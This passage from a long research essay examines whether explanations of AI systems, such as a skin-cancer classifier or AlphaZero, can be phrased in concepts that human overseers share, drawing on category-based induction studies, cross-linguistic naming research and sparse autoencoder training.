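Results from four people can show that such learning is possible, but not how common it is or what caused it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant. A cruder test that ignores the size of each change is less conclusive. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved.

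The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than the number of players. The researchers checked that the earlier version of AlphaZero learned more from a concept's puzzles than from random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, raise this possibility but think it is less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas.

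A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players could predict AlphaZero, which is one of an overseer's tasks. They don't show whether a player could tell when one of AlphaZero's concepts had led to a bad move.

### Searching without a list of concepts

Researchers can also use SAEs to look for a language model's own concepts. Peng and colleagues argue for this use from a comparison of earlier results.

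Most of the disappointing results come from tasks that start with a concept. One evaluation used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activity directly. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using an SAE. Peng and colleagues attribute the first result to the information lost when an SAE imperfectly reconstructs the model's activity.

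The encouraging results come from open-ended searches. One team trained an SAE on representations of news headlines and selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged with them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar search through people's ratings of chatbot answers found that raters often preferred toxic answers. Developers train models on such ratings, so an overseer would want to know this, but might never have thought to check.

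Another team used a tool similar to an SAE to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active when the first line ended, and further experiments confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues point out that the level of the feature mattered, because if it had responded to all animals, the researchers could hardly have told whether the model was planning or improvising.

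But "rabbit" is an everyday word. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not specify it beforehand, and they note that it may be familiar once found. Their evidence therefore supports starting from the model when looking for concepts, but it doesn't show that overseers need a new vocabulary to understand the concepts found this way.

Starting from the model also makes mistakes easier to catch. Once a concept has a name, people can label examples of it themselves and check whether it predicts the outcome, without relying on the SAE again. This matters because an SAE's features depend partly on the size of its dictionary. The check works only if people can recognise the concept, so unfamiliar concepts have to be taught first.

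### Time, pupils and drift

Learning a model's concepts takes time even when the words are familiar. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested people with concept bottleneck models, which use concepts defined by humans. These models were easier to interpret than ordinary networks, but people still needed several interactions to understand how the models reached decisions. Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles to study three or four concepts. A busy dermatologist could learn a few new concepts this way, but not a dictionary of thousands, so someone would have to choose which ones are worth learning.

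Grandmasters are also unusual pupils. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected the concepts to be just beyond what such players already knew, and they say other people may need to be taught differently. A chess player can also test an idea by playing out the moves, whereas a dermatologist may wait days for a biopsy result.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how a wider group of human players improved at Go after AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. They did so without anyone first extracting and naming a concept from the program's activity. The same work adds that models can now explain their reasoning in English, which favors the view that existing words are enough.

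A concept can change as it passes from the model to a person. Two players may agree on a move for different reasons, so a grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move has not necessarily learned the concept the weights represent. A stricter test would use positions where the weights and the player's account of the concept predict different moves. In dermatology, a tester could edit photographs so that the pigment network looked atypical but lacked the ratio the classifier responds to, then ask a trained dermatologist to predict the classifier's output.

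Retraining the classifier may also alter or remove the concept while doctors go on using the word. Some meanings survive a change of model, as "lack" did between Gemma and Gemini, but a designer can't assume they will. Each new version would need the same tests, and doctors would sometimes need new lessons.

### Expert words were new once

An advocate of teaching can reply that every expert vocabulary began as unfamiliar concepts that people had to learn. Hewitt and colleagues mention the "forks" and "pins" of chess, which players developed over many shared games and discussions. Dermatologists had to learn "atypical pigment network" from examples, much as the grandmasters learned from puzzles. The effort can be worthwhile over a whole career, and the expert shift suggests that specific concepts eventually become as quick to use as everyday ones.

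This answers the complaint about time well, but the worry about drift less well. A fork in chess will mean the same thing next year, and any player can point to one on the board and correct a beginner who misuses the word. Doctors can't correct each other this way about a classifier's concepts, because they can't look inside it.

The comparison works best for a concept that people can see in the input and that stays the same when the developer updates the model. The ratio of line thickness to gap width might be such a concept. A teacher could show it in photographs, and a doctor who doubted a colleague's reading could measure it. If it separated melanomas from harmless moles, dermatologists might adopt it even in clinics that don't use the classifier.

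## Whether people reason at the level at which they name things

All four policies assume that a person who understands the concept in an explanation will also draw the right conclusions from it. Suppose the skin classifier has flagged a mole because of an "atypical pigment network". To predict its next decision, a dermatologist has to judge whether the classifier will flag every mole with such a network, every mole with odd pigment, or only moles with networks very like this one. Psychologists call this category-based induction, inferring that what is true of some members of a category is true of others.

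Most evidence for the basic level comes from tasks such as naming pictures and recognising them quickly, rather than from reasoning tasks. If people reason at a different level from the one they use to name things, an explanation in everyday concepts could be easy to read and still lead to poor predictions.

### The rank of "oak" and "robin"

The doubt arises from the dispute over living things. Rosch's students treated "tree" and "bird" as basic, whereas Berlin had found the most important level one step lower in traditional communities. Folk classifications of plants and animals usually have three to six ranks. Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), in *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, used these examples, among others, in a study with Americans:

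| Rank | Plant | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | plant | animal |
| Life form | tree | bird |
| Generic species | oak | eagle |
| Folk specific | red oak | bald eagle |
| Varietal | common red oak | white-collared bald eagle |

Berlin called the middle rank "folk generic". Atran and colleagues prefer "generic species" because most of the large animals and trees that ordinary people notice are the only local species of their genus, so people seldom need to separate genus from species. The rank matches scientific classification only loosely, since "bat" covers a whole order of mammals. Categories at this rank tend to have short names of their own, and Berlin thought they stood out so clearly in nature that they were "crying out to be named".

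In *Conceptual organization*, Medin and Waxman consider two reasons why Rosch and Berlin might disagree, besides the students' limited knowledge of nature. The students may have lived among fewer kinds of plants and animals. The two researchers also measured different things. Berlin relied heavily on naming and Rosch's team more on perception, but neither asked people to make inferences.

### How far a property reaches

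Coley, Medin and Atran (1997), in *Does rank have its privilege?*, tested whether people reason at the level at which they name things. They tested 15 Itzaj Maya aged 54 to 80, who live in the Guatemalan rainforest and know its plants and animals well, and then 30 American students, and ran two follow-up experiments of the same size as the student one. The students came from Northwestern University, near Chicago, where a separate survey had found that undergraduates knew little about trees. More than 90% had heard of oaks and maples, but fewer than half had heard of lindens, alders or sweetgums, which are all common near the campus.

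Each question gave a property of one category and asked whether it extended to a wider one. A student might read that all trout have enzyme X, then rate from 1 to 9 how likely it was that all fish have it. The researchers asked the Itzaj about diseases instead. If all green agoutis (a kind of rodent) could catch a certain disease of the heart, could all other agoutis catch it, or at least some? The researchers chose properties that the participants knew nothing about, so nobody could answer from memory.

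Someone who reasons at the level of "fish" should confidently extend a property from rainbow trout to trout and from trout to fish, and hesitate only at "all animals". Someone who reasons at the level of "trout" should hesitate one step earlier, at "fish". Confidence dropped at the earlier step among both the Itzaj and the students. Coley and colleagues write that they had expected this of the Itzaj but not of the students, whose basic level was supposed to be "tree" and "fish".

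Atran's team ran a companion study with 12 Itzaj and 21 people raised in Michigan. Each participant answered more than 50 questions, which covered every step from a lower rank to a higher one, and chose between "all", "some or few" and "none". The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the answers depended on where the wider category stood in the hierarchy:

| Dividing line | Itzaj | Michigan |
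|---|---|---|
| Between kingdom and life form | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Between life form and generic species | 37.2% | 19.5% |
| Between generic species and folk specific | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The line between "bird" and "eagle" mattered far more than the other two. The category a question started from made little difference. For example, a property of all white-collared bald eagles supported a conclusion about eagles roughly as well as a property of all bald eagles did.

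The groups differed in smaller ways. The Michigan participants were more willing than the Itzaj to generalize to a whole life form. When a question started from a specific fish such as the rainbow trout, they answered 39% of the time that all fish would share the property, but only 4% of the time that all animals would. The Itzaj drew an extra distinction below the generic species for trees, which they have tended for centuries. They also readily extended diseases to all fish, probably because they believe that water carries disease especially well. Knowledge therefore changed the details much as the expert shift would predict, but the main drop in willingness to generalize came at the same level in both groups.

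This comparison has two gaps. Nobody had given the Itzaj Rosch's tests, so their basic level was only presumed, and the Americans' two levels came from different students, tested about twenty years apart. *Knowledge, expectations, and inductive reasoning within conceptual hierarchies* (2004) closes the second gap. Its participants, children and adults, listed features of concepts such as "plant", "tree", "oak" and "desert oak" and also rated inferences to those concepts. The number of features tended to rise most at "tree", while confidence in the inferences tended to rise most at "oak".

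For man-made objects such as chairs and hammers, the levels varied more between hierarchies, but the two measures agreed more closely. So the evidence for a difference between knowing and inferring is strong for living things but much weaker for man-made objects.

The recognition results may be less firm than they look, even for living things. In *Expertise Effects on the Biological Basic Level*, Proffitt (1997) repeated the test in which a spoken name helps people detect a briefly shown picture, using tree experts, birdwatchers and students. The results for man-made objects largely matched those of Rosch's team, but for plants and animals no level met the criteria for being basic. Students may therefore have most to say at the level of "tree" even if hearing that word doesn't help them detect pictures of trees best.

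### A hidden nature or a pattern of names

Coley and colleagues explain the students' answers by separating knowledge from expectation. A student who can list few facts about maples may still expect maples to have much in common. Atran and colleagues trace this expectation to a belief that each species has a hidden inner nature, which makes its members look, grow and behave as they do. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran give the example of a tadpole and a frog, which people consider the same animal although they look different and live in different places.

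People may assume that a hidden nature exists without knowing what it is. Medin and Atran call this assumption an "essence placeholder". Evolutionary biologists reject the idea that species have essences, but the theory could still be right because it is about how people think.

A simpler explanation may be that the students extended each property only as far as the names shared a word. "Red oak" contains the word "oak", so even somebody who has never seen one can tell that it is a kind of oak, but "oak" does not contain the word "tree". Coley and colleagues accept that the students rely largely on language, whereas the Itzaj can also draw on experience.

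One follow-up experiment by Coley and colleagues removed this advantage in the names. Medin and Waxman report that the generic species remained the privileged level in every study. Atran's team adds the theoretical objection that language can mark "oak" as an important word, but that alone does not explain why people expect oaks to share enzymes or diseases.

Adults in the 2004 experiments also reported how similar they believed the members of each category to be. For living things, these beliefs predicted the adults' inferences, but the number of features they knew did not. For man-made objects, both did. This is good evidence that expectation can guide inference without much knowledge, but it doesn't show where the expectation comes from. People might think all oaks are alike because they suppose oaks share an inner nature, or because one short word covers them all.

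If a short name is enough to create the expectation, someone reading an explanation may assume that the classifier treats everything called a "pigment network" alike, even if it doesn't. A longer phrase might lead the reader to predict more cautiously from the same facts. If the expectation instead depends on a belief about living kinds, a label for a pattern in a photograph may not produce it.

Readers may also infer something from the level at which a concept is named. According to *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, by Medin, Coley and colleagues, people assume that the facts they are given are relevant to the conclusion they have to judge. A doctor who reads "atypical pigment network" could reasonably suppose that the designer chose that term over "unusual dark lines" for a reason. But the designer may have used it only because the training images came with that label.

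### Why experts may prefer similar cases

An overseer usually has more than one decision to learn from, and has to judge which set of cases supports a broad conclusion. In 1990, the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed a standard account of such judgements, the similarity-coverage model. In this model, an inference is strong if the known cases resemble the new one or cover the wider category well. Coverage is the average similarity between each member of the category and the known case most like it.

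Suppose the only mammals are jaguars, leopards, mice and rats. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to its near relative and 0.2 to the other two. If jaguars and leopards have a certain protein, their coverage of "mammal" is (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4, or 0.6. If jaguars and mice have it, the coverage is (1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9) / 4, or 0.95. The model therefore predicts that people will find varied cases more convincing than similar ones. Psychologists call this preference the diversity effect and had found it reliably in American students.

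López and colleagues (1997) compared Itzaj Maya with students at the University of Michigan. Participants first sorted cards of local mammals into groups, showing which animals each population considered similar. The researchers then told them, for example, that wolves and deer have one disease and wolves and coyotes have another, and asked which disease all the other mammals on the island have. The students chose the disease of the more varied pair 96% of the time. Coley and colleagues report that the Itzaj did so 35% of the time, reliably below the 50% expected from guessing, although a later account gives 38%.

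The Itzaj had no trouble with hypothetical questions, since they answered those about similarity and typicality much as the students did. They also understood why variety can be useful. When buying several bags of corn, they preferred to inspect one cob from each of two bags instead of two cobs from the same bag.

Their reasons for choosing the similar pair were ecological. One woman judged a disease of rats and mice more likely to spread than a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She thought that rats and mice live close enough together to infect each other, whereas tapirs and squirrels had probably needed something like a bat to bite them both. The questions have no correct answer, but her reasoning used information about how diseases travel that the similarity-coverage model leaves out.

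This could have been a difference between Maya and American culture, so the researchers put similar questions to the Chicago tree experts who had sorted trees by botany or by use. In early results, taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71% and park maintenance workers only 27%. One question compared a disease of two kinds of birch with a disease of a pine and a willow. Nearly all the maintenance workers expected the birch disease to affect more kinds of tree, often because birches get diseases easily and cities plant many of them.

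Schooling did not explain the contrast, since experts with and without a college degree gave similar answers. Coley and colleagues speculate that the way people learn a subject may matter more. Maintenance workers learn about trees mostly on the job, while taxonomists and landscapers are more likely to have studied trees formally. The Itzaj, like the maintenance workers, learn through experience, in their case with animals in the forest.

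The full study, *Expertise and category-based induction* (Proffitt, Coley and Medin, 2000), used three versions of the task. Experts judged which disease would affect more other kinds of tree, judged which would affect all trees, or listed the trees that a disease would spread to. Across these tasks, the preference for varied evidence was weak or absent. The experts often inferred that a disease would affect the rest of the same folk family, such as the maples, but went no further. They also considered how it might spread. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, a later review by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, reports that 56% of the experts' justifications mentioned causes or ecology, such as resistance to disease or whether a tree was native.

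Bailenson and colleagues (2002) combined the two comparisons by testing American bird experts, American students and Itzaj Maya on birds from both North and Central America. The three groups sorted the birds in broadly similar ways, but the experts' groupings were closer to the Maya's than to the students'. The groups differed more when making inferences. Only the students' inferences closely followed the existing models. The Maya commonly reasoned from causes and ecology, and the American experts used a mixture of strategies.

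Asking overseers to sort images or reasons into groups shows a designer which ones they consider similar, but it may not show how they will make predictions. The tree experts and the Itzaj could produce orderly hierarchies and then rely on something other than those hierarchies when asked about disease.

### Diseases follow food webs

Comparing varied and similar evidence shows only that experts depart from one model. Shafto and Coley (2003) found out more directly what experts used instead. They told commercial fishermen and students that a pair of sea creatures shared either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta", and asked which other local creatures would have it.

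The students relied on similarity whether they were asked about the unknown property or the disease. Fishermen asked about the property did the same, but a separate group of fishermen asked about the disease used the food chain. They were more likely than average to extend the disease to animals that eat the infected creatures, but not to animals that the infected creatures eat. People with the same expertise therefore reasoned differently depending on what they had to predict.

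Similarity cannot easily explain this one-way pattern, because a herring resembles a tuna about as much as a tuna resembles a herring. In *Inductive reasoning about causally transmitted properties*, Shafto, Kemp and colleagues model a disease that spreads along a food web. Each species has some chance of catching the disease from outside the web, and each infected prey has some chance of passing it to a predator.

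Suppose a food web contains only herring and the tuna that eat them. To use invented figures, each species has a 0.1 chance of infection from outside, and infected herring have a 0.5 chance of passing the disease to tuna. If herring have the disease, tuna avoid it only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the chance that tuna have it is 0.55.

The inference from tuna to herring is weaker, because tuna could have caught the disease elsewhere. The chance that both species have it is 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.055. The chance that only tuna have it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If tuna have the disease, the chance that herring have it too is 0.055 / (0.055 + 0.09), or about 0.38. The fishermen also drew stronger inferences from prey to predator than from predator to prey.

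In an experiment that used new food webs with familiar animals, this model predicted only people's inferences about diseases, while a model based on the animals' family tree predicted only their inferences about genes. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the students in the fishing study may have understood that predators can catch diseases from prey, but did not know which creatures ate which. If so, the students lacked a few facts rather than the ability to reason from causes.

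That is encouraging for anyone who has to explain a system to non-experts, because a designer can supply missing facts. In the ruler example, suppose doctors usually place a ruler beside a mole only when they are already worried about it. The classifier may then have learned to treat rulers as a sign of melanoma. A person who knows this can predict that the classifier will miss more melanomas in photographs patients take at home without a ruler. Replacing "ruler" with "measuring tool" or "plastic ruler" would not help anyone make that prediction, because the overseer would still not know why the ruler was in the picture.

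### From living things to classifiers

Most of these experiments concern plants and animals, and none asked anyone to predict a machine. Whether the results carry over to explanations of AI models is untested. Coley, Shafto and colleagues offer some evidence from another subject, describing a study in which 186 students reasoned about alcoholic drinks or animals. With drinks, which they knew well, the students gave more causal explanations when asked about getting sick than when asked about a chemical. With animals, the type of question made no difference.

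The same review describes a study of musicians that suggests circumstances matter as well as knowledge. Participants rated arguments such as "Bach and Bob Marley use technique X, so all composers do" from 1 to 7. With time to think, non-musicians rated the arguments that similarity favours 1.65 points higher than the others. Musicians and composers rated them only 0.65 points higher, which was not a reliable difference. One expert explained that Mozart and Bon Jovi are more alike than they seem because both use a strong beat.

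When the researchers hurried a second group of musicians, the gap grew to 1.22 points and became reliable. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, but the result fits the idea that experts fall back on general similarity when they are short of time. If dermatologists do the same, they may use a causal explanation when they investigate a suspected fault and ignore it when they have fifty referrals to clear.

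The main obstacle to applying this research is that an overseer makes predictions about both the patient, such as whether a mole is likely to be cancerous, and the classifier, such as whether it will call the mole cancerous. The fishermen's knowledge was useful because diseases can pass from prey to predator. A dermatologist's knowledge of how tumours grow helps to predict the patient's condition, but it could make it harder to predict the classifier's output if the classifier responds to visual patterns that have little to do with biology. A layperson who judges only by appearance might then predict that output better than the dermatologist does.

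People seem to trust "oak" because they expect oaks to be alike inside, and that expectation works well for many biological properties. They have no comparable reason to expect a classifier to treat every "atypical pigment network" alike. A designer could keep the term that the dermatologist recognises most easily and state separately which networks the classifier responds to, for example those with thick lines but not those with thin ones. The term would help the dermatologist find the sign in the image, and the added statement would help them predict the classifier's next decision.

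## Whether overseers share one vocabulary

Two dermatologists, one in Chicago and one in Madrid, may both read that the skin classifier reports melanoma for an "atypical pigment network" with thick lines. This explanation helps them predict the classifier's next decision only if they apply "atypical" and "thick" to roughly the same lesions. A single vocabulary for all overseers requires such agreement on every word, both across languages and among speakers of the same language.

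### The same containers under different names

In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), Malt, Sloman and colleagues showed photographs of 60 everyday containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. Some participants named the containers and others sorted them by similarity. The most common name covered 19 of the containers in English ("jar"), 28 in Spanish (*frasco*) and 40 in Chinese (*ping*). Spanish speakers put some of the English "bottles" under *frasco* with the jars and gave the other bottles several different names, so the groups did not fit neatly inside one another.

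Speakers of all three languages sorted the containers much more similarly than they named them. They largely agreed on which containers resembled which, so the differences in naming did not come from seeing the containers differently.

Words for seats show the same problem more simply. English speakers distinguish a seat for one person ("chair") from a seat for several ("sofa"), while Chinese speakers distinguish hard seats (*yizi*) from padded ones. Suppose a cleaning robot stops at every seat for one person and gives the explanation "because there was a chair". If a translator chooses the usual word, *yizi*, a Chinese overseer may wrongly expect the robot to stop at a wooden bench and carry on past a padded armchair.

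The broader word "furniture" would only make the explanation vaguer. "A seat for one person" would work, but somebody first has to notice that the two words differ. The designer could also show pictures of things that made the robot stop and things that didn't. The sorting results suggest that people in different countries would see much the same resemblances in those pictures, though the robot may not group things that way.

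### What people mention in a picture

A translated explanation also keeps the original writer's choice of what to mention. In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2024) studied how that choice varies across 31 languages, using people's descriptions of 3,600 photographs. They machine-translated the descriptions into English and linked the nouns to WordNet. They also checked by hand which of 25 broad kinds of thing each photograph contained, to calculate how often people mentioned each kind when it was present.

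On average, people mentioned animals, food and other people in about two-thirds of the descriptions where they could have, but jewellery in only 7%. Mentions of sky, plants and mountains varied most between languages. Speakers of neighbouring or related languages tended to mention the same things, but the tendency was weak (correlations of 0.34 and 0.26).

Only two people per language had described each photograph, too few to compare languages. For English and Japanese, Berger and Ponti therefore used a collection of about 120,000 photographs, each with roughly five descriptions per language. The Japanese descriptions mentioned clothing about twice as often as the English ones, and the English descriptions mentioned buildings 1.4 times as often as the Japanese ones. The instructions may account for some of this, because the English writers had to leave out unimportant details and the Japanese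 writers did not.

These habits affect which concepts people list for a system. An English-speaking team might leave shirts off the list for a system that picks people out of security footage. If the system relied on shirts, translating its explanations would not reveal that.

The languages look more alike in how specific their descriptions are. In all 31, most of the nouns came from the middle of WordNet's hierarchy, which Berger and Ponti take as support for Rosch's basic level. This support is limited because the writers had instructions to name things "as specifically as practical", and the translation program may have replaced words that have no English equivalent with more general ones. A hierarchy with most of its entries at middle depths would also produce this pattern if people picked words from it at random. The result does suggest that no language community describes pictures mainly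 in terms like "object" or "animal".

How specific a description can be also depends on what the writer has seen before. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), which compares English, German and Dutch, contrasts the label "street organ" with "unusual looking vehicle". Someone translating the vaguer phrase into Dutch can't tell that it refers to a street organ, even though many Dutch readers would have recognised one. It would be safer to have people who live where the overseers do label the system's concepts separately in each language than to label them once in English and translate the labels.

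### How sure "I think" sounds

Explanations often include a phrase about how certain the system is, and such phrases can be stronger or weaker in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening of a chatbot's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Because the same people answered in both languages, the researchers could separate the effect of language from other differences between nations.

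When an answer expressed strong certainty, people relied on it 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is common in Japanese, so a reader may take "I think" as politeness rather than a warning.

Rathi and colleagues estimate that people would accept a wrong answer that sounds certain more often in Japanese than in English, even though GPT-4o, one of the models tested, hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers and only about 4% of its English ones. They multiply the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong by the share of strongly worded answers that people rely on. This gives 0.149 × 0.789, or about 11.7%, for Japanese and 0.113 × 0.663, or about 7.5%, for English.

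The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions and the raters agreed only moderately on how strong each phrase was. Newer models may also word their answers differently, but they will not remove readers' habits. A clinic that translates "possibly melanoma" word for word cannot assume that its doctors will order a second check equally often in every language. A percentage would avoid the choice of phrase, but numbers overwhelmed some users of the bird app.

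### How many concepts of a finch there are

A designer who works in a single language still has to consider differences between individuals. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the versions of a common concept held by people in the United States. They assigned each of 1,799 participants one of ten animals or ten American politicians. A person assigned "finch" answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so most had a settled opinion.

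The researchers then grouped the people who had been given the same word by how similarly they answered. They used a statistical model that prefers few groups but adds more when the answers support them, since a single group would hide real differences and a separate group for each person would reveal no shared patterns. Before it considers the answers, the model treats people as joining groups one at a time. The tenth person, for example, has a 1 in 10 chance of starting a new group and a 6 in 10 chance of joining a group that already has six members. The answers can then outweigh these starting odds, after the model allows for the 12% of cases in which people contradicted themselves.

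With about 90 people per word, Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. To estimate how many versions they had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many groups contain only one person, there are probably others that the sample didn't reach. The basic formula is:

estimated total = groups found + (n − 1)/n × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

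Here n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 100 people fall into 10 groups, including four with one member and two with two. The formula adds 0.99 × 16 / 4, or about 4, for an estimated total of 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version, and their highest estimate for the whole population was about 50 groups.

Two people chosen at random often held different versions of the same concept. The chance that they shared a version ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals, depending on the word, and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

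People were mostly unaware of this. On each question, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Their guesses tended to be about two-thirds whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%, and rose reliably only when agreement was nearly universal.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether adjectives such as "smart" or "majestic" applied to the same animals and politicians. Their answers fell into a similar number of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues point out that the disagreement may be about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals. Either would be a problem for an overseer, because an explanation could easily contain the word.

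These results seem to conflict with the containers study, where people agreed about similarity but differed over names. Part of the reason may be that Malt's team compared averages for each language, and averages can match even when speakers of the same language disagree. The tasks also differed. Someone sorting photographs of jars can see what the jars have in common, but someone comparing a finch with a whale and a penguin has to decide what kind of similarity counts. Two people could know the same facts about penguins and still answer differently if one thinks of them as birds and the other as sea animals.

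### Who takes part in studies of explanations

Researchers who test AI explanations have seldom looked for such differences. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 studies from 2012 to mid-2022 in which people used or judged explanations of AI decisions. In 193 of them (93.7%), they found no sign that the researchers had considered whether culture might affect the results. Ninety-nine studies did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 sampled only people from WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), 9 sampled only people from elsewhere, and 11 sampled both. The United States appeared in 53 studies, compared with 13 for Britain.

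Most of these researchers nevertheless wrote about "users" or "people" in general. Peters and Carman found such broad conclusions in 75 of the 107 studies, and 63 of those 75 had only WEIRD participants. They also checked 34 literature reviews, and 28 of them did not mention culture.

Peters and Carman suspect that AI explanations suit some cultures better than others. In several psychology experiments, Americans tended to explain a person's behaviour by character or beliefs, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often mentioned roles, rules or circumstances. Most AI explanations are closer to the first style, because they describe what happened inside the model. Peters and Carman propose alternatives. For example, a system that now tells students it "thinks" an exercise matches their level could instead tell them that the exercise suited most users at that level.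 None of the 206 studies had compared the two styles, so the suggestion is still a hypothesis. It also concerns the kind of reason given, not its level, but they mention an experiment in which East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did, and that could affect the choice of level. They warn against treating everyone in a country as alike.

Their review ended in 2022. Two recent studies show that narrow sampling continues, though not how common it is. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions with participants based only in the United States. The researchers acknowledge that people elsewhere may respond differently. For *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), researchers recruited 128 people from any country in August 2026 but required fluent English, which excludes most people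 who would need a translation.

### The same system in several countries

A few researchers have begun testing the same system with people in different countries. In *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, Said, Kang and Potinteu tested a chatbot built on GPT-4 with 297 people in Germany and South Korea, and varied how much contextual information it gave. Korean participants trusted it more and saw AI as more of an opportunity than German participants did. People trusted it less on debated subjects such as migration than on health or entertainment. How they responded to the added context depended on both their country and the topic, so a designer who tested it only in Germany could have drawn the wrong conclusion about Korea.

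Larger projects have studied trust in AI generally. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues questioned 1,921 people from 20 countries for *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), which includes a study of 1,100 people in ten countries, reports that making a chatbot more humanlike affected trust differently in different places. These studies show that researchers can recruit large samples across many countries, but neither compares general with specific concepts.

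The Worldwide Universities Network, a group of research universities, describes a closer test (WUN, 2026). People in several regions will ask an AI about matters such as medical test results, some using a version with explanations and others using standard ChatGPT. The organisers plan to measure trust, understanding, confidence and willingness to use AI again. Adding a few answers with deliberate errors would let them measure whether the explanations help people in each region notice when the AI is wrong.

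### Which tasks the differences would harm

People probably share enough vocabulary for most purposes. Speakers of three languages saw the same resemblances among containers, and Itzaj Maya and Americans stopped generalizing at the same rank of plants and animals. Even Marti's participants fell into a limited number of groups and agreed almost completely about some attributes. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale can still both pick out the penguin in a photograph.

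That common core is enough for an overseer who has to check whether a visible thing is present. If an explanation reads "ruler", doctors in most countries will find the ruler or see that there isn't one. The remaining differences do more harm when an overseer has to predict the system's next decision, because the overseer then has to judge which other cases are similar enough to count. Marti's participants differed in that judgment.

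The harm is probably greatest when an organisation combines the judgements of many overseers. Suppose a company asks reviewers in five countries to flag every conversation where its AI agent was "manipulative", and the reviewers in one country flag twice as many as the others. The agent may behave worse in that language, or the local word may also cover ordinary persuasion. The company can't tell which from the totals alone. Reviewers within one country could disagree just as much, and the results for politicians suggest they may disagree more about contested words than about names of animals. Asking the reviewers whether they mean the same thing would not help much, since people tend to assume most others agree with them.

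The company could find out by first having all the reviewers label the same 50 conversations, translated where necessary, and comparing the results. It could keep the words reviewers apply consistently. If a definition and some examples don't make the labeling of a word more consistent, it could ask reviewers to record something more concrete, such as whether the agent invented a deadline to hurry the customer.

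## Whether concepts found inside models have a fixed level

The usual tool for finding concepts inside a model is an SAE, and the features it finds depend heavily on how someone sets it up. This matters because a designer whose overseers don't share one vocabulary might hope to take the concepts from the model instead. A search inside the skin classifier might find "atypical pigment network" but nothing as general as "abnormal spot" or as specific as "thick brown lines near the edge". If every careful search returned the same list, much of the argument about levels would be settled.

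### How an SAE is trained

An SAE takes in the model's activity at one point in its computation, which is a long list of numbers. Its first half, the encoder, converts the list into a strength for each feature in the dictionary, and most of these strengths are zero. Its second half, the decoder, stores a list of numbers for each feature. It multiplies each list by the feature's strength and adds up the results to make a copy of the original activity. Training adjusts both halves to lower a score called the loss:

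loss = squared difference between the activity and its copy + λ × amount of feature activity

The number λ sets how strongly training discourages active features. Some SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input. Both methods are meant to produce a short list of features that a person can read.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder has no term for how general a feature is. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the demand for few active features as "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability", and this demand often harms general concepts first.

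### How "punctuation" and "Lily" go wrong

Suppose a language model's activity is (2, 1, 0) at a comma and (2, 0, 1) at a question mark. The first number is the same for both marks, so it represents punctuation in general, and the other two show which mark it is. Suppose also that both marks are equally common and that each active feature adds 0.1 to the loss. Three possible dictionaries then compare as follows:

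| Features in the dictionary | Squared error | Active features per mark | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "punctuation" (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| "comma" (2, 1, 0) and "question mark" (2, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| "punctuation" (2, 0, 0), "comma" (0, 1, 0) and "question mark" (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

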